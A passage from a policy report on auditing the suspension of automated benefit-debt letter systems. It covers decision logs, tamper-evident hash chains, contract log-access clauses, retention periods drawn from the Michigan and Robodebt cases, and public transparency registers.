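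Only nine minutes passed between the order to stop and the last halt, but the order came about fifty hours after the first warning. Forty wrong letters had gone out on Wednesday morning before anybody noticed the fault, and the other 91 went out on Thursday and Friday, when the manager already knew of two misread payslips. If the record had started with Friday's phone calls, the agency would appear to have dealt with the problem in 33 minutes. An auditor should therefore check the time of the first warning before anything else.

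The notices reveal a smaller problem. The housing office had the wrong scores all weekend, and somebody there might have used them.

The duty officer should be able to stop the letters on a Friday evening by giving a one-sentence reason, without first filling in ten fields. The software can add most of the times, and the overpayments team can complete the rest of the record the following week.

### The decision not to stop

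On Wednesday, the overpayments manager considered the two payslips and let the letters continue. The system logs for that night show an ordinary run. They would look exactly the same if the manager had never heard about the payslips, so the agency needs a separate entry for a decision not to stop:

> Wednesday 10 March, 15:40. Two payslips from one employer read twice. I checked both files and think the scanner fed them through twice. Both debts corrected. I will look again at noon on Friday. *Overpayments manager*

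This decision was defensible, because the manager could stop the process after two matching errors but did not have to, and a scanner fault was a plausible explanation. The mistake was that nobody checked again by noon on Friday. Without the entry, an auditor would probably have blamed Wednesday's decision and missed the forgotten check.

The Michigan and Australian cases were harder to reconstruct because they lacked such entries. The court could not tell which Michigan director had received the agency lawyer's advice against the fraud rules, and Karen Harfield's suggestion to declare a major incident over Robodebt is known from her own account. A short note written on the day would have been better evidence in both cases.

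Harfield's superior also insisted on deciding what counted as a major incident. GSA's March 2026 draft would have required contractors to give government staff a way to "report operational concerns without requiring incident classification". That channel was meant to get feedback to the contractor, but an agency could set up a similar one to its own overpayments manager and duty officer, so that a caseworker can report a worry without first classifying it.

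Not every complaint needs an entry. A reasonable threshold is that somebody suspects the error affects more than one case.

### How an auditor checks a record

The people who write a suspension record have an interest in how it reads. An auditor should compare it with documents that other people made for other purposes:

- **System logs** from the agency, the vendor and the print contractor show when each part halted. Their clocks may differ by several minutes, so the auditor should compare the clocks before alleging that a time is false.
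- **Access rights**, as they stood that evening, show whether the duty officer's account could hold the letters and who else could have done so.
- **Staff rotas** and overtime claims show who was actually working.
- **Outgoing letters** appear on the contractor's postage bill. The contractor wants payment for every letter, so it has a good reason to count them all. If the agency held Saturday's batch, there should be no postage charge for that day.

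Suppose all the records match except the rota. The access log shows that the regular duty officer's account ordered the stop at 17:58, but that officer had swapped shifts with a colleague. The colleague's own account couldn't hold letters, so the colleague got the officer's password by text message and used it.

All the times in the record are correct, and the stop prevented 81 wrong letters. But it worked only because the officer happened to look at a phone. The agency had checked that somebody was on duty every evening, but not that everyone on the rota had a working account. It should fix the accounts and be lenient with the colleague, because disciplining someone for stopping the letters would discourage the next duty officer from doing the same.

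The auditor then looks for suspensions that should have happened but didn't. Complaints, appeal decisions, caseworkers' corrections and vendor notices contain warnings, and the auditor can search some of these by computer. For example, the agency must suspend the process when caseworkers make three or more corrections for the same reason in one day, so the auditor can list every such day and check for a matching suspension. If there is none, either the manager ignored the rule or the corrections never reached the manager.

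When warnings are scattered, the auditor can read a random sample of about 60, as in the daily check of letters, and see whether each one reached someone with the authority to stop the process.

A small municipality may go a year without a suspension, in which case this search is most of the audit. An empty file is good news if caseworkers made few corrections, but if they made hundreds with the same cause, an empty file is much more worrying than one with three suspensions.

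### Tamper-evident logs

The vendor's own log is often the only evidence of when its software halted, and the vendor loses money when letters are late. A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change an entry unnoticed.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. If one character of the text changes, the hash changes completely, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

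*hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

Suppose the software halted at 18:25, and the vendor later changes the log entry to 18:07. The hash stored with that entry no longer matches it. If the vendor replaces the hash, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

A vendor that alters an entry could recalculate every later hash and produce a chain that looks intact. To prevent this, the vendor's system sends the newest hash to the agency at regular intervals, say every hour, and the agency keeps it. The vendor can't rewrite an entry made before the last message and still match the hash the agency holds. Entries made since that message are unprotected, so the system should also send a hash as soon as it carries out a suspension.

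If the log matches the hash the agency received, nobody has altered the entries since then, but they may have been wrong from the start. The software may have recorded "halted" while letters kept going out, or its clock may have been wrong. The log also won't show a warning that nobody entered, or that someone used an account with a borrowed password.

### Log access and audit rights in the two contract texts

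The European Commission's model clauses are considerably more useful to an auditor than GSA's March draft, which was written with data security in mind.

| | EU model clauses | GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | The supplier keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends | The contractor keeps relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data |
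| Seeing logs | Real-time access is optional; the buyer can request any information needed to show compliance | The contractor provides tools for keeping detailed records of how it processes government data |
| Audit | Once a calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification, with staff interviews and site visits | Automated tests at any time and existing documents on request, but no site visits or interviews |
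| End of the contract | The supplier hands over the logs | The contractor deletes government data, including logs, unless the government directs otherwise in writing |
| Publication | The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions | The government keeps the contractor's confidential documents private unless the law requires disclosure |

Under the EU audit right, if the auditor finds defects, the supplier must fix them within a reasonable period that the buyer sets, or it is in default. The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit shows that the supplier broke its obligations. The supplier can't suspend its duties over a dispute about that fee.

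One weakness is that a suspension doesn't give the buyer a right to an audit. If the agency had used its yearly audit in February 2027, it could not have demanded another after the March suspension until January 2028, unless the vendor had substantially modified the system. Adding "and after any suspension" to the clause would solve this. The agency should also choose the optional real-time access, since a duty officer checking whether the scoring has stopped can't wait for an answer to a formal request. The clauses bind only the supplier, so the print contractor needs a similar term.

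GSA's 90-day period would not have helped with the misread payslips, because it starts with a security incident and a misread payslip isn't one. The deletion rule could do real damage, because an agency that forgot to send a letter before the contract ended would lose the vendor's logs of every suspension. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft kept the rule.

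The final text, in force since October, requires contractors to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and to show compliance through documents such as subcontractors' attestations, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If that period starts at half past five on a Friday, the report is not due until half past five on Monday, after Saturday's letters have reached people's homes. The final text also excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the outputs that count as government data. A log line showing when the scoring halted might fall under that exclusion, giving the vendor an argument for keeping it.

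Will's account of the final clause mentions no period for keeping logs. An agency should not assume that the clause still requires even the 90 days, and should set its own period in each order.

### How long to keep the evidence

Deadlines for legal challenges are a starting point for deciding how long to keep suspension records. In England, a person normally has at most three months to seek judicial review of a public decision, but usually has six years to bring a claim for breach of contract. The US Contract Disputes Act also allows six years for claims between an agency and its contractor.

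People often discover a fault in a system long after their deadline to appeal has passed. Michigan gave claimants 30 days to appeal, and years later its agency reversed roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which would also have been too short in Michigan. The state's software, MiDAS, started in October 2013, so under that minimum the agency could have deleted its first logs in April 2014, the month a judge first blamed the software.

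It seems sensible to keep records of suspensions and of decisions not to stop, along with the related logs, for six years after the restart or until the last related claim closes, whichever is later. Ordinary logs need a shorter period, but nobody knows in advance which will matter. The Michigan and jobseeker systems ran for 15 and 27 months after the first credible warning, so keeping ordinary logs for three years would have covered both, though not Robodebt.

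Storage costs are hardly an obstacle. If each of 3,000 payslips a day produces ten log lines of 500 bytes, the logs for a year of 250 working days take up less than four gigabytes.

Under the EU clauses, the supplier hands over its logs at the end of the contract and then has no further duty to keep them. From that day, whether the evidence survives depends on the agency's own retention rules, so somebody should check those rules before the files arrive.

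### Privacy, secrecy and reputation

Three years of logs about people on benefits contain a lot of sensitive information, and European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. Most of that information doesn't need to be in the logs. An auditor can work with case numbers, times, software versions and scores, while the payslips stay in the case files under their own retention rules. Letson and colleagues describe a similar approach in GSA's June draft, which would have required contractors to keep audit logs that track processing without capturing the government data itself. The case numbers in a tamper-evident log should be random codes, with the list of names stored elsewhere, so that the agency can delete a name without breaking the chain.

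The vendor's callback protects against most hoax calls, but security staff may still worry that a detailed record would show outsiders how to halt a public service with one. The agency can leave phone numbers and account names out of the published version, since auditors need them but the public doesn't. If a record describes an exploitable weakness, the agency can delay publishing that part until the vendor has fixed it.

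Vendors have a fair claim to commercial secrecy over how their software works, so the June draft let them withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. A suspension record contains none of these. It does reveal how often a product fails, which a vendor might prefer to keep from competitors, but customers have a strong interest in knowing. The contract should state that the times, scope and case counts of a suspension are not confidential.

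A harder problem is that managers will write their records with an auditor in mind. For example, they may write "cause under active investigation" when nobody has started investigating. Auditors can catch false times and numbers by comparing the record with postage bills and rotas, and the agency can require staff to mark late entries as late. The agency should also avoid judging managers by how few suspensions they have. But if two managers agree by phone to let a batch go and neither writes it down, an auditor will find out only if someone else left evidence, which is the main reason to sample complaints from the public.

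Vendors can hide stops as well. Suppose an engineer halts scoring for two hours overnight, fixes a bug and catches up before morning. No letter is late, and the vendor may think that reporting the stop would only harm its reputation. Its customers still need to know, because the scores from before the repair may be wrong. The 72-hour rule in GSA's final clause might not cover this stop, since the vendor may not have violated anything. The agency can require vendors to report every stop within one working day and penalize only unreported stops. It can check compliance by looking for gaps in the flow of scores.

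### What should be public

Someone who received a wrong debt letter on Thursday may assume the debt is real and pay it unless they learn that the agency stopped sending such letters on Friday. A public summary of each suspension could give the dates, the reason in plain words, what stopped, how many people the fault affected, how they can get a correction, and which role approved the restart. It should leave out staff names, case details and phone numbers. For small groups, the agency may have to give a range instead of an exact number, because "one person in this village" could identify someone.

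UK public bodies can record some of this in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing the algorithmic tools they use. Central government departments must publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The template covers who owns the tool, how people review its outputs, how someone can appeal, and its risks. It has no dedicated field for who may suspend the tool or for past suspensions, but a department can add both under the headings on human review and risks.

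Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of their AI systems since 2020. A buyer elsewhere in the EU can prepare for its own register by keeping the optional register article in the Commission's model clauses. The article lets the buyer publish the supplier's technical documentation and instructions for use, including the description of the human oversight measures, and obliges the supplier to help with registration. A buyer that deletes it may have to negotiate over what it can publish.

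Evidence from the UK and US suggests that many public bodies do not complete such registers fully. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the UK register had only 33 records that January, almost a year after the government made the standard mandatory for departments. More have appeared since. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office examined the AI use inventories of 20 federal agencies and found that 15 contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

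Both bodies were checking basic facts that rarely change, such as what a system is for. A list of suspensions would probably be even less complete, because each new entry is needed within days, from staff who are busy correcting letters. The agency could avoid relying on anyone's diligence by generating the public summary from the suspension record and requiring the head of service quality to confirm that it has been published before the letters restart.
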